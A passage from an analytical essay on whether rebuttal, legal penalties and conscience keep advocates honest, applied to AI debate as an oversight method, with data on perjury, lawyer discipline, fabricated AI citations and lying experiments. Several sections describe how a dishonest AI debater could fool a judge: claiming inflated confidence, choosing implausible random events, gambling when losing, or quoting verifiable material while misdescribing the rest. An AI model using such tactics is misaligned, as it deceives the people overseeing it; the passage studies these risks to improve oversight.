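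Irving and colleagues proposed that exposing one flaw should be enough to win. Under that rule, the thirteen unanswered claims do not help the liar, and making more claims only gives the opponent more targets. The opponent only has to show that the liar's account fails, not offer a complete alternative. But the rule depends on the judge applying it, and Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after seeing the debater caught out on a weaker one. If the judge is strict, an honest debater who makes a careless slip would lose too.

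The rule helps less when no single step is clearly false. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. Irving and colleagues suggested making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence. But a liar could claim 99.9% for every step, which would make the conclusion look about 90% likely. The opponent would then have to convince the judge that a step is 99% certain rather than 99.9%, which is nearly impossible for one step on its own. Irving and colleagues recognised but did not solve a closely related problem with simulations that involve chance, where a liar could choose random events that each look plausible but together produce a wildly improbable outcome.

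An honest debater in this position could argue that nobody can settle the question in the time available. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward such admissions of ignorance when the debater can justify them. That would at least stop the liar from winning by default. But if judges reward admissions too readily, debaters will claim that nothing can be known. Researchers would notice debaters pleading ignorance all the time, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, and its opponent could not show this.

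Rebuttal also does less to deter an advocate who is already losing. If her chance of winning is 5%, exposure can lower it by at most 5 percentage points, so a lie that would add 10 points if it went unexposed improves her chances unless the risk of exposure is above 67%. A lawyer in that position would still risk losing her licence. Irving and colleagues noted that a losing debater might take such gambles, as Go players do when they start a risky fight because the margin of defeat doesn't matter. They suggested that judges could give a score between −1 and 1 instead of a simple win or loss, so that a lie that turned a narrow defeat into a heavy one would lower the debater's score. Judges would then have to decide the margin as well as the winner.

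## How often dishonest advocates are caught and punished

Opponents do not rebut every lie, but legal penalties could make up for that if courts and regulators applied them often enough. Enforcement records show how many people were punished, but not how many lied.

### Perjury cases

TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that publishes federal enforcement data, listed two new prosecutions and eight convictions under section 1621, the older federal perjury offence, for fiscal year 2026 up to May. Most of the convictions probably came from cases that began in earlier years.

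These counts understate how often federal courts punish lying. TRAC usually classifies a case by its lead charge, so a perjury count added to a fraud indictment may not appear. The counts leave out obstruction charges based on false testimony and the longer sentences that judges give defendants who lie at their own trials. State prosecutors also bring perjury cases, and state courts hold most American trials.

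Even so, federal perjury cases look too few to support the argument that rare penalties deter. In the earlier example, a lie worth 2,000 was not worth telling if the witness faced a one in 500 chance of a conviction that would cost 1,000,000. If federal prosecutors brought ten perjury cases a year and won them all, the chance would be that high only if witnesses told no more than 5,000 such lies a year. Federal courts receive more than 250,000 civil lawsuits in a typical year, so one such lie in every 50 lawsuits would reach that limit, even without criminal trials.

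In England, two politicians went to prison for lies they told while suing newspapers. Jonathan Aitken's libel case collapsed in 1997 when airline and car-hire records contradicted him, and a court jailed him for 18 months in 1999. Jeffrey Archer won £500,000 in 1987 with the help of false evidence. He kept the money until a friend told a newspaper that Archer had asked him for a false alibi, and a court jailed him for four years in 2001. Archer's case shows that perjury law can punish a lie that fooled a jury, though the sentence came 14 years after the verdict.

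### Sanctions by judges

A judge who catches a lawyer lying can punish her without a prosecutor. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will, and that its legal arguments are not frivolous. A judge can fine her if the certification is false. Section 1927 of Title 28 of the United States Code lets a judge make a lawyer personally pay the extra costs she caused by dragging out a case unreasonably and vexatiously.

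Rule 11 covers only court papers, and section 1927 covers only lawyers, not their clients. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that judges also have an inherent power to punish bad faith. Russell Chambers had agreed to sell a Louisiana television station, then changed his mind, tried to put the property out of the court's reach, and wore down the buyer with false and frivolous filings. The trial judge ordered him to pay the buyer's legal costs, almost $1 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4.

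The same power has limits when the lie is discovered late. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Haeger* (2017), a family sued Goodyear after their motorhome crashed. They repeatedly asked for the company's tests of the tyre but settled without seeing all of them. Months later, their lawyer learned from a newspaper article that Goodyear had disclosed other test results in a different lawsuit. The trial judge awarded the family $2.7 million, roughly everything they had spent on lawyers since Goodyear's first dishonest response. The Supreme Court rejected this approach and held that, without the safeguards of a criminal trial, a judge may award only the costs that the misconduct caused.

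Limiting the penalty to the opponent's wasted legal costs is fair to whoever pays, but it weakens deterrence. Suppose that hiding a document saves a company 1,000,000 and costs its opponent 700,000 in wasted legal work, and that the opponent finds out one time in five. The company's average penalty is then 140,000. To deter it with money alone, a court would have to charge more than 5,000,000 each time the company was caught.

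The history of Rule 11 is a rough test of whether weaker penalties lead to more dishonesty. Judges rarely used the rule before 1983, when an amendment required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry and judges to impose a sanction for every violation. Thousands of published decisions followed, many of them about sanctions rather than the original dispute. Critics objected that judges were punishing not only careless or dishonest lawyers but also civil rights plaintiffs who made ambitious claims.

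In 1993 the rule became much milder. Judges may now choose whether to impose a sanction, which must be no larger than deterrence requires. Fines normally go to the court, so the opponent has less to gain by asking for one. A lawyer who wants an opponent sanctioned must first send them the motion and wait 21 days. If the opponent withdraws the challenged claim in that time, the motion cannot go ahead.

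A lawyer who signs a claim she knows to be false can therefore keep it if nobody notices, and she can usually withdraw it without a fine if an opponent objects. A judge can still raise the matter without waiting, and the lawyer may lose the judge's trust or face discipline. But the 1993 rule relies mostly on rebuttal to deal with the lies that opponents catch.

In 2005 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed 278 federal trial judges. About 85% believed that groundless litigation had not grown since the harsher rule was replaced in 1993, which suggests that the rule had not been deterring many baseless claims. Asked which rule they preferred, 87% chose the current one over the 1983 version or a stricter one then before Congress.

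The survey is some evidence against the view that honesty depends on severe court sanctions, but it concerns groundless claims, which are not always lies. The judges were also relying on memory and could not count lies that nobody exposed. Some may have liked having more discretion. Section 1927, courts' inherent power and professional discipline all survived the amendment, so the survey only compares two levels of penalty.

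### From complaint to disbarment

Discipline is the penalty lawyers have most reason to fear, because it can end their careers. Illinois publishes unusually detailed disciplinary records. Its Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) oversees about 97,000 lawyers, and the ARDC's *2024 Annual Report* follows complaints from filing to the state Supreme Court.

Anyone can complain to the commission, which in 2024 opened 4,706 investigations involving 3,352 lawyers, about 3.5% of the profession. It also finished 4,528 investigations, some from earlier years. Staff closed 1,944 of these after a first review because the complaint did not describe misconduct that called for an investigation. They closed another 2,422 after looking into them further, often because the evidence was too weak or the lawyer had fixed the problem.

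Before staff can bring charges, a panel of two lawyers and a member of the public must normally agree that there is enough evidence. Of the finished investigations, 77, or 1.7%, led to formal charges. Another panel then hears the charges, either side can appeal to a review board, and the Illinois Supreme Court makes the final decision in serious cases. In 2024 the court disbarred 17 lawyers, suspended 25, put 11 on probation and censured or reprimanded seven.

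Illinois is stricter about bringing charges than the country as a whole, or perhaps receives weaker complaints. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*, a post by an insurer of lawyers, reproduces the ABA's count of 2,872 lawyers publicly disciplined in 2018, about 0.23% of practising lawyers in the places that reported. Since 1998 the yearly rate has stayed between 0.22% and 0.38%. More recent state figures show how the ratio of complaints to punishments varies:

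| Place and period | Complaints | Lawyers disciplined | Complaints per lawyer disciplined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 states and Washington, D.C., 2018 | 83,073 | 2,872 | 29 |
| Washington State, 2024 | 1,822 | 50 | 36 |
| Illinois, 2025 | 5,586 | 63 | 89 |
| California, year to June 2025 | 17,635 | 154 | 115 |

The Illinois row comes from ARDC's *2025 Annual Report Highlights* and the California row from the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The ratios are approximate because one lawyer may receive several complaints, discipline often comes years after the complaint, and some cases start without one. A quarter of the Illinois sanctions in 2025 also repeated a punishment imposed by another state.

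In Washington State, the number of lawyers disciplined fell from 50 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, and disbarments fell from 15 to seven, according to the state bar association (WSBA, 2026). In Pennsylvania, where more than 72,000 lawyers register each year, *Disciplinary Board Issues 2025 Annual Report* lists 14 disbarments and 19 suspensions, not counting temporary ones. Neither state's figures show how many of these lawyers had lied to a judge.

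### How many of them deceived a court

In Illinois, 68% of the sanctions in 2024 involved dishonesty, deceit or misrepresentation, according to ARDC's *2024 Annual Report Highlights*. That category includes stealing from clients and lying to them about missed deadlines. Of the 46 formal complaints filed with the Hearing Board that year, 32 alleged fraud or deceit, but only seven alleged a misrepresentation to a court or similar body.

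Even those seven may not all involve lies told to win a case. In a 2025 example from the Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois Supreme Court Disbars 2, Suspends 17 in Latest Disciplinary Filing*, a Chicago lawyer took $388,000 from two matters he was handling, then hid the theft by misleading his clients and a court about whether the money was available. Clients notice missing money, so they are more likely to report theft than a misleading argument.

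Most complaints come from people who cannot easily tell when a lawyer has deceived a judge, or who have no reason to object. Clients and former clients made 52% of the Illinois complaints in 2024, and a client who won with the help of a lie is unlikely to complain. Opposing parties made 24%. They often think the other side lied but seldom have proof. Judges and other tribunals made 38 complaints, or 0.8%.

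Lawyers report misconduct to ARDC less often than other people do, but their reports are more likely to lead to formal complaints. From 2010 to 2024, about 9.5% of lawyers' reports did so, compared with 1.8% of all other grievances. Lawyers know which conduct breaks the rules and can attach the documents that prove it. Illinois lawyers also have a strong incentive to report, because in *In re Himmel* (1988) the state's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for a year for failing to report another lawyer's theft.

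Ohio's figures suggest a similar pattern. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's *Disciplinary Case Statistics* lists misrepresentation or false statement as the main allegation in 5% (about 177) of the 3,537 grievances that investigators opened in 2025. These include alleged lies to clients and others as well as to judges. The state's Supreme Court decided only 19 contested or agreed disciplinary cases that year, for misconduct of every kind.

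California's records suggest that lawyers are seldom disciplined even after a judge has found that they did something wrong. Courts there must report sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, except those for failing to hand over evidence. From July 2019 to June 2025, the State Bar of California received 457 reports of sanctions from courts and others, and imposed discipline in 55 of those cases, or about 12%. Lawyers themselves reported 770 sanctions in the same period, and 20 of those cases ended in discipline. Some sanctions were probably reported in both ways.

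Judges impose sanctions for missed deadlines and poor preparation as well as for lies, so many of these lawyers may not have deserved further punishment. But the fine is usually the only official punishment, and when discipline does follow, it is slow. The eight cases based on reported sanctions that California's disciplinary court closed in the year to June 2025 took more than four years on average.

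The case of Drexel Bradshaw, a California lawyer who managed an elderly client's property, took nine years. The state charged him in 2016 after he used the client's money to pay a construction company he controlled. One panel recommended disbarment, and another cleared him completely. After the state's Supreme Court sent the case back, the second panel recommended six months' suspension. In July 2025 the Supreme Court disbarred him, partly for misleading several courts about his connection to the company.

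The punishment may also be modest. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes a deputy city attorney in Los Angeles who made false statements in a written declaration and a deposition about a sham lawsuit that city officials had helped to arrange. He accepted a 30-day suspension. A lawyer considering a lie therefore cannot assume she would be disbarred, even if someone reported and proved it.

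Discipline also falls unevenly. In 2024, 36 of the 60 lawyers disciplined in Illinois worked alone, although only a quarter of the state's private practitioners do. Firms with more than 25 lawyers employ about 43% of private practitioners but accounted for two of the 60. Large firms may supervise their lawyers better. They also tend to represent companies, which can sue or change firms when something goes wrong and so have little need to file complaints. If discipline mostly reaches lawyers with individual clients, it does little to deter lying in the largest cases, where there is the most to gain from it.

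### Prosecutors

Prosecutors are the advocates whose lies can do the most harm, and they face fewer outside penalties than other lawyers. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), a man sued his prosecutor after a court set aside his murder conviction, claiming that the prosecutor had knowingly used false testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors have absolute immunity from damages for presenting the state's case, even if they act dishonestly. The justices feared that prosecutors would otherwise spend their time defending themselves against people they had convicted. They added that the public was still protected because prosecutors could face criminal charges and were unusual among officials in their "amenability to professional discipline by an association of his peers."

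Discipline can keep advocates honest only if somebody imposes it. *Preventable Error* (Ridolfi and Possley, 2010), a study for the Northern California Innocence Project, found 707 cases between 1997 and 2009 in which California courts explicitly held that prosecutors had committed misconduct. Over roughly the same period, ten of the 4,741 public disciplinary actions against California lawyers involved prosecutors, and only six of those concerned their handling of a criminal case.

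Courts also use "misconduct" for honest mistakes, such as an improper remark in a closing speech, so some of the 707 findings may not involve dishonesty. *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2020) looked at a more serious group of cases, the first 2,400 exonerations in a national register of wrongful convictions. Misconduct by officials contributed to more than half of these convictions. Prosecutors were disciplined in some way in about 4% of the cases where they had committed misconduct.

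More recent California figures do not suggest much change. From July 2019 to June 2025, the State Bar received 57 reports from courts and others that a judgment had been changed or reversed because of a lawyer's misconduct or similar failings, and it imposed discipline in one such case. In a separate category for prosecutors, which covers deliberately withholding evidence, it received no reports in that period, though one older case ended in discipline. These figures exclude misconduct that the State Bar may learn of from news reports or appeals.

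The case of Ken Anderson, a Texas prosecutor, shows how much harm an advocate's dishonesty may have to do before it is punished. At Michael Morton's murder trial in 1987, the judge asked whether the prosecution had any more evidence that favoured the accused, and Anderson said it had none. The file contained a statement that Morton's small son had seen somebody else commit the crime. Morton spent almost 25 years in prison before DNA testing cleared him. Anderson, by then a judge, resigned in 2013, gave up his law licence and accepted a sentence of ten days in jail for contempt of court.

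The defence could not have shown at the trial that Anderson's answer was false, because he had the only copy of the evidence. The penalty came a quarter of a century later, too late to affect what he did.

A 1998 federal law requires Justice Department lawyers to follow the ethics rules of the states where they work. In 2026 the department proposed to review complaints against its own lawyers before state regulators do, and to ask the states to wait for the result. Supporters can point out that political opponents may use complaints to harass government lawyers. But the department would be the first to judge whether its own lawyers had misled a court, at a time when many judges have complained that they have. In *Imbler*, the Supreme Court protected prosecutors from lawsuits partly because they are subject to professional discipline, so a weaker disciplinary process would also weaken the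 justification for that protection.

### Citations to cases that do not exist

False statements by lawyers usually take some effort to prove, but anyone with access to a legal database can discover in a few minutes that a court decision was invented. Since 2023, lawyers have repeatedly filed arguments containing citations that AI writing tools made up. These filings are an unusual chance to see what happens when false statements are easy to detect and increasingly likely to be punished.

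The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers relied on six nonexistent decisions in a claim against an airline. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. He said that using an AI tool was not itself improper, but found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they stood by the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them.

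Penalties have since grown. In 2025 an Illinois court ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay nearly $60,000 over a filing with a fake citation, including $10,000 from the lawyer himself. In a California insurance dispute the same year, two law firms had to pay about $31,000. Fake citations are easy to detect if someone looks them up, but the retired judge handling that dispute wrote that they had almost persuaded him, and that he discovered the problem only when he tried to read the cases.

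In England, the High Court considered two such cases together in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025). In one, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research and filed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The judges listed the possible consequences, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation. They thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but decided against them, partly because she was very junior. They referred both lawyers to their regulators.

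The publicity did not stop the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI tools invented. It contained about 120 cases in late May 2025, two years after *Mata*, and more than 500 by early November. Charlotin told reporters that he had gone from finding about two cases a week to two or three a day.

In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, reasoned in *Johnson v. Dunn* that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. Instead of fining three lawyers from a large firm, she removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to show her decision to their clients, their opponents and the judges in their other cases, so that the penalty would affect their reputations.

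The rising count does not prove that penalties failed. Many more people were using AI tools in 2025 than in 2023, and opponents and judges had learned to check for invented cases. The rate of such cases per AI-assisted filing might therefore have fallen while the total grew. Many of the people in the database were also representing themselves, so they had no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*.

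More importantly, most of these lawyers were probably careless rather than dishonest. A lawyer who knows that a case is imaginary has little reason to cite it, since the opponent can expose her in minutes. Penalties affect carelessness differently from lying. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that checking the citations in a brief takes work worth 600, the tool has a 5% chance of having invented one, and somebody notices an invented citation 80% of the time. With a fine of 5,000, skipping the check costs the lawyer 200 on average, which is less than 600, so a purely selfish lawyer skips it. With a fine of 60,000, skipping it costs 2,400 on average, so she checks.

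That works only if she believes the 5%. If she thinks the tool is as reliable as an ordinary legal database, she expects no fine, so larger penalties will not help until somebody tells her the risk. A liar, by contrast, knows there is something to find. The spread of fake citations is therefore poor evidence that penalties fail to deter lies, although it shows that many lawyers sign statements to a court without checking them.

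Some honest mistakes become lies, as when a lawyer cites a fake case by accident, learns that it is fake and then defends it. Judges have good reason to reserve their heaviest penalties for this, because lawyers would be more tempted to cover up a mistake if correcting it honestly brought an equally large fine.

### Why a small number is hard to interpret

Two states could each report punishing ten lawyers this year for lying to a court, even though the risk of punishment differed greatly between them. If lawyers in the first state told 100 such lies, the chance of punishment was one in ten, which deterred all but a few. If lawyers in the second told 100,000, the chance was one in 10,000. A third state might also punish ten lawyers even though hardly any lawyers there thought about the penalty, because most were honest by habit or expected their opponents to catch them.

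Whether discipline deters lying in Illinois depends heavily on how many lies lawyers tell, which is unknown. In the opening section's example, a lawyer working for a third of the winnings gained about 667 from a lie. If being caught would cost her a career worth 1,000,000, a one in 1,500 chance of being caught is enough to deter her. Seven formal complaints in Illinois in 2024 alleged misrepresentation to a court or similar body. If every one ended in disbarment, the chance would be at least one in 1,500 as long as Illinois lawyers told no more than 10,500 such lies a year, or about one for every eight active lawyers.

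That seems possible, so discipline might be enough to deter small lies by lawyers who value their licences. It is much less likely to deter large ones. In a case worth 10,000,000, the same lawyer would gain about 66,700 from a lie, so the chance of disbarment would have to be one in 15 to deter it. Seven disbarments would then be enough only if lawyers told no more than 105 such lies a year. Both calculations also overstate the deterrent, because some of the seven will be suspended instead or not punished at all.

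A fall in the number of punishments may mean that lawyers have become more honest or that enforcement has changed. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered 148 sanctions in 2010 and 60 in 2024, while the number of registered lawyers grew by more than a tenth. Over that period, the state's disciplinary commission began to put more emphasis on education and now aims to discipline lawyers only when necessary. It also investigated fewer complaints in 2024 than in 2010. The commission does not offer its alternative to discipline to lawyers accused of dishonesty, so that programme cannot directly explain a fall in cases about lying.

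In 2018 Nevada publicly disciplined 0.78% of its lawyers and Illinois 0.11%, according to Lawyers Mutual. If punishment were the main reason lawyers are honest, Nevada's judges should hear fewer lies than Illinois's, other things being equal. Nobody can check this from the disciplinary figures, because here too a high rate might mean strict regulators or dishonest lawyers.

To estimate how often dishonest advocates are caught, researchers would need a measure of lying that does not depend on complaints. DNA evidence comes close in a few old criminal cases, since it can prove a conviction wrong whether or not anybody complained about the prosecutor. This makes the 4% figure for discipline after exonerations more informative than most. But the figure covers only cases with surviving biological evidence or some other route to exoneration, and those are the cases where misconduct did the most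 damage.

Researchers could run a better test using fake citations. Lawyers and people representing themselves can both be fined for these, but only lawyers can lose their licences. If researchers knew how many filings each group prepared with AI tools, they could check whether the rate of fake citations fell faster among lawyers after a well-publicised suspension. If it did, that would suggest that the threat to their licences made lawyers more careful, but would not show that it made them more truthful.

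The most direct method is an audit. New Jersey's Supreme Court already has investigators examine the client accounts of randomly chosen law firms. A court could similarly audit a random sample of closed cases, checking every citation and comparing lawyers' factual claims with the documents each side held. The number of lies in the sample would give an estimate of the total, and dividing the number of lawyers punished by that total would estimate the probability of punishment, which the arguments about deterrence depend on. Software could easily check the citations, but a lie like Anderson's would be much harder to find because the auditors would need the prosecutor's own file.

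## Experiments that add and remove penalties for lying

Researchers in a laboratory know the right answer, so they can count every lie, which isn't possible with enforcement records. They can also add a penalty for lying while leaving the rest of the contest unchanged.

If rebuttal alone keeps advocates honest, competing experts should tell the truth even when lying carries no penalty, and the people listening to them should choose well. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment that tested both predictions with 324 students at a large public university.

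### Two experts and a maths problem

Each student had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, an American college entrance test. A correct answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents, and a blank earned nothing. A control group worked alone. The other students first heard from two "experts", fellow students whom the experimenter had picked at random and shown the correct answer. Each expert told the listeners "a" or "b" and was free to lie.

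One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert's pay worked the opposite way. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could win or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The listeners knew that one expert had an incentive to help them, but not which one. Everyone sat behind partitions, and the experimenter drew the experts again for each problem, so nobody could build a reputation.

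In theory this is cheap talk, so the listeners should ignore both experts. Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules in several ways:

- **Fines.** An expert paid $15, $5 or $1 for every false statement. The experimenter always knew when an expert had lied, so the fine was certain.
- **Checks.** The experimenter checked both statements, either every time or half of the time, and silently replaced any false answer with the true one. In some versions, an expert whose lie turned up in a check also paid $1 or $2.
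- **Reasons.** Each expert had up to three turns to argue for an answer and respond to the other expert, either for free or at $1 a turn. They could write their own reasons, choose from a menu of sound and unsound ones, or stay silent. The listeners then read a transcript.

Only the $15 fine was large enough to make honesty the better choice for a selfish expert in every case. The expert who profited from errors gained $1 for each listener who switched from the right answer to the wrong one, because a 50-cent loss became a 50-cent gain. A lie that fooled all 11 listeners was therefore worth at most $11. By the same arithmetic, a $5 fine should deter only lies that would fool five listeners or fewer, and a $1 fine should deter hardly any.

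The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points. The first column of results compares experts with those who competed under no extra rules, and the second compares listeners with students who worked alone. "Uncertain" means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Rule added to competition | Truthful statements by experts | Correct answers by listeners |
|---|---|---|
| $15 fine | +44 | +56 |
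| $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
| $1 fine | +41 | +51 |
| Certain check, no fine | +22 (uncertain) | +54 |
| Certain check, $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| 50% check, no fine | +5 (uncertain) | +23 |
| 50% check, $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
| 50% check, $2 fine | +35 | +40 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 (uncertain) | +44 |
| Reasons at $1 a turn | −5 (uncertain) | +43 |

### Why a $1 fine worked

The $1 fine raised truthful statements by about as much as the $15 fine. These estimates are imprecise because the analysis rests on 492 statements spread over 11 conditions. The effect of the $1 fine could plausibly be anything from 15 to 67 points, so small and large fines may still differ in their effects. Listeners also answered more accurately under the $15 fine than under the $5 one. Even so, the smallest fine changed what experts said far more than you would expect from their financial interests.

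Some experts may have cared more about a certain loss of $1 than about an uncertain gain. Others may have taken the fine as a sign that lying was against the rules, and wanted to follow the rules whatever the size of the fine. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the fine worked mainly as a rule, a plain ban might have done nearly as well among people who care about rules, and neither would do much to deter someone who cares only about money.

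Checking without a fine had no clear effect on truthfulness because an expert who benefited from the listeners' errors risked nothing by lying. If the experimenter checked a lie, the listeners heard the true answer, as they would have from an honest expert, and otherwise the lie reached them uncorrected. In the opening section's formula, the loss from exposure was zero (*c* = 0), so lying benefits such an expert at any rate of exposure below 100%.

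Exposure in court is usually more damaging, because the judge learns who lied and may doubt everything else that person said. The experiment therefore shows that quietly correcting lies fails to deter liars, but not that exposing them would fail too. Adding a $1 fine to the 50% check cost a liar only 50 cents on average, but it increased the estimated rise in truthful statements over competition alone from 5 points to 41.

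When the experts' answers were certain to be checked, listeners heard only true answers and knew it, but still got some problems wrong. Boudreau and McCubbins talked to students afterwards and attributed this to boredom, mistakes and curiosity about what would happen if they ignored the experts. No rule about experts could therefore have made every decision by these listeners correct.

### What competition achieved without penalties

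Boudreau and McCubbins write in their summary that competition "induces enough truth telling to allow jurors to improve their decisions," but their estimates support a weaker claim. Across all the problems on which experts competed without extra rules, listeners earned about 6 cents more per problem than students working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Listeners also answered a larger share of problems correctly, and that improvement was statistically significant.

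Most of the benefit came from problems on which both experts gave the true answer, where listeners were about 37 points more likely to be right. Listeners seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth, which was a good assumption because both experts lied on only two occasions. On the other problems, listeners earned no more than the control group. Their rate of correct answers was an estimated 14 points higher, but the confidence interval just includes zero.

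So listeners did well when the expert with a reason to lie chose not to. This was against his own interest, since the truth was easy to recognise when the experts agreed. Competition didn't force him to be honest. He may have thought the problem was too easy for a lie to work, disliked lying, or not tried very hard.

### When the experts could argue

The version with reasons most resembles AI debate. Two informed speakers took turns, a less informed reader decided from the transcript, and that decision set the speakers' pay. Nobody fined the speakers for lying, and the $1 charge per turn applied to honest and dishonest arguments alike, much like the length penalties that Kenton and colleagues added to their AI debaters' reward.

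In this version, the expert who was paid for correct answers always told the truth, and the expert who was paid for errors always lied. The second expert could have stayed silent but never did so to avoid lying, so listeners always faced two conflicting answers. They still answered correctly 43 to 44 points more often than students working alone, and in most comparisons they did significantly better than listeners who heard bare answers.

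This supports only half of the rebuttal view. Hearing both sides argue helped people choose correctly, but it did not make the advocates honest. A supporter of AI debate might be content with that, because the main purpose of a debate is to help the judge decide. But the judge reaching the right answer does not show that both debaters were truthful.

The results also give some support to legal penalties. Unlike reasons, fines changed what the experts said, and they helped listeners at least as much as reasons did. Fines raised earnings by 23 to 29 cents per problem compared with working alone, while reasons raised them by 13 to 15 cents. Earnings may be a better guide to the quality of decisions than accuracy, because a wrong answer earns less than a blank, while the two count the same toward accuracy.

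The experiment's design removed reputation, so its results are not evidence of how reputation affects honesty. An expert who faced the same listeners for twenty problems under her own name might have behaved differently.

One expert profited directly from listeners' mistakes, so he had no honest way to win. An AI debater assigned to defend a wrong answer is in the same position, but one that can choose its answer, as Irving and colleagues wanted, can win by being right.

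### Harder problems and weaker listeners

The results that matter most for AI debate come from listeners who could not have solved the problem themselves. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) reanalysed the same experiments in *Competition in the Courtroom* to study these listeners. They split the listeners at the median SAT maths score and counted a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it.

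With competition alone, weaker listeners earned an estimated 7 cents per problem and stronger listeners earned 19. Under a $15 fine, weaker listeners earned 35 cents and stronger ones 36. Under a $1 fine, they earned 28 and 32 cents. When experts exchanged reasons for free, weaker listeners earned 27 cents and stronger ones 34.

Reasons helped the weaker listeners a lot but did not clearly bring them level with the stronger group. Boudreau and McCubbins concluded that reasons closed the gap between the two groups, which is too strong for the version in which experts paid $1 a turn. The gap there was 11 cents, almost the same as the 12 cents under competition alone, but the estimate was less precise, so they could not rule out chance. The weaker listeners were weak only by comparison, since they included people who had outscored 87% of test-takers nationally.

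Difficulty mattered much more than skill. The table shows estimated earnings per problem, and a listener who always answered correctly would earn 50 cents. One estimate exceeds that maximum because it comes from a statistical model.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Competition alone | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Free exchange of reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
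| $1 fine | 44 cents | 36 cents |
| $15 fine | 53 cents | 40 cents |

Arguing helped listeners as much as a $1 fine did on easy problems, but on hard ones it helped no more than hearing the answers alone. If listeners answered every hard problem, 12 cents would mean getting 62% of them right, and 36 cents would mean 86%. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that listeners could not follow the experts' reasons on hard problems, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying. Either would be a serious problem for AI debate, which people hope to use on questions that the judge cannot answer alone.

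Listeners had only 60 seconds to read the transcript and answer, though, and the experts were students with three short turns rather than skilled debaters. More time and better arguments might have helped. Some of the other estimates for hard problems look unreliable. With a 50% check, listeners earned 43 cents if the fine was $1 and only 14 cents if it was $2, and it's hard to see why the larger fine should have been so much worse. The gap between fines and reasons is more believable because it appears for both sizes of fine in the table and for both versions of the exchange. Listeners also earned 12 cents when experts paid to argue.

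### Checking part of a story

Judges can often verify some of what an advocate tells them but not all of it. Burdea, Montero and Sefton studied this situation in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2023), with 540 participants at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were. In one version, the hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted the hand, and the receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

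When the receiver had to rely on the sender's word, she made the right decision 52% of the time, slightly less often than if she had ignored the message and rejected every hand. When she could look at one card of her choice, she was right 78% of the time. When the sender chose which card to show, she was right 77% of the time. In another version, where a total of 9 was enough, the figures were 64%, 87% and 83%. The receiver did about equally well whoever chose the card, so the power to pick what to check, which is roughly what cross-examination gives a lawyer, added little here.

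Verification had much less effect on honesty. With the threshold at 11, senders told the truth about 12% of bad hands when nobody could check, and about 19% to 20% when the receiver saw a card. Neither increase was statistically significant. Verification did change how senders lied. A sender holding a 7 and a 2 would typically report the 7 truthfully and claim the 2 was a 4, just enough to reach 11. Senders who reported a bad hand as good claimed exactly the minimum total about twice as often when the receiver could choose a card to check.

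A lawyer can mislead by producing a genuine document and misdescribing the rest of the file. Participants in the laboratory did the equivalent, and AI debaters could too when the judge can verify their quotations but not the claims built around them.

Checking did not make these senders more honest because being caught in a lie left them hardly worse off than telling the truth. Receivers almost always rejected a bad hand when the sender admitted to it, and they rejected it about 95% of the time when they caught the sender lying. Boudreau and McCubbins's experts were in the same position if they profited from errors, and so is a lawyer whose client will certainly lose if the judge learns the facts.

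Senders with good hands could win honestly, so they had something to lose by lying. Without checking, they reported their cards accurately 81% of the time. When the receiver could choose a card to check, this rose to 92%, a statistically significant increase. The risk of exposure seems to deter advocates who can win honestly more than it deters those who can't, which is an argument for letting AI debaters choose their own side. That argument rests on one comparison, however, and the corresponding rise with the lower threshold, from 78% to 89%, was not significant. The experiment also had no opponent, so it tested checking by the judge rather than rebuttal.

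### Conscience

Some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them and nobody could catch them. If conscience accounts for most honesty, penalties and rebuttal contribute little to it, and an AI debater trained only to win might lack the main thing that keeps people honest.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, people privately roll a die and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody else sees the roll, so everyone could safely claim the maximum, but on average participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the highest report paid $1 and honest reports paid 50 cents on average, participants would take home about 62 cents on average.

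In these studies, this restraint persisted even when payments rose 500-fold and when participants repeated the task up to 50 times.

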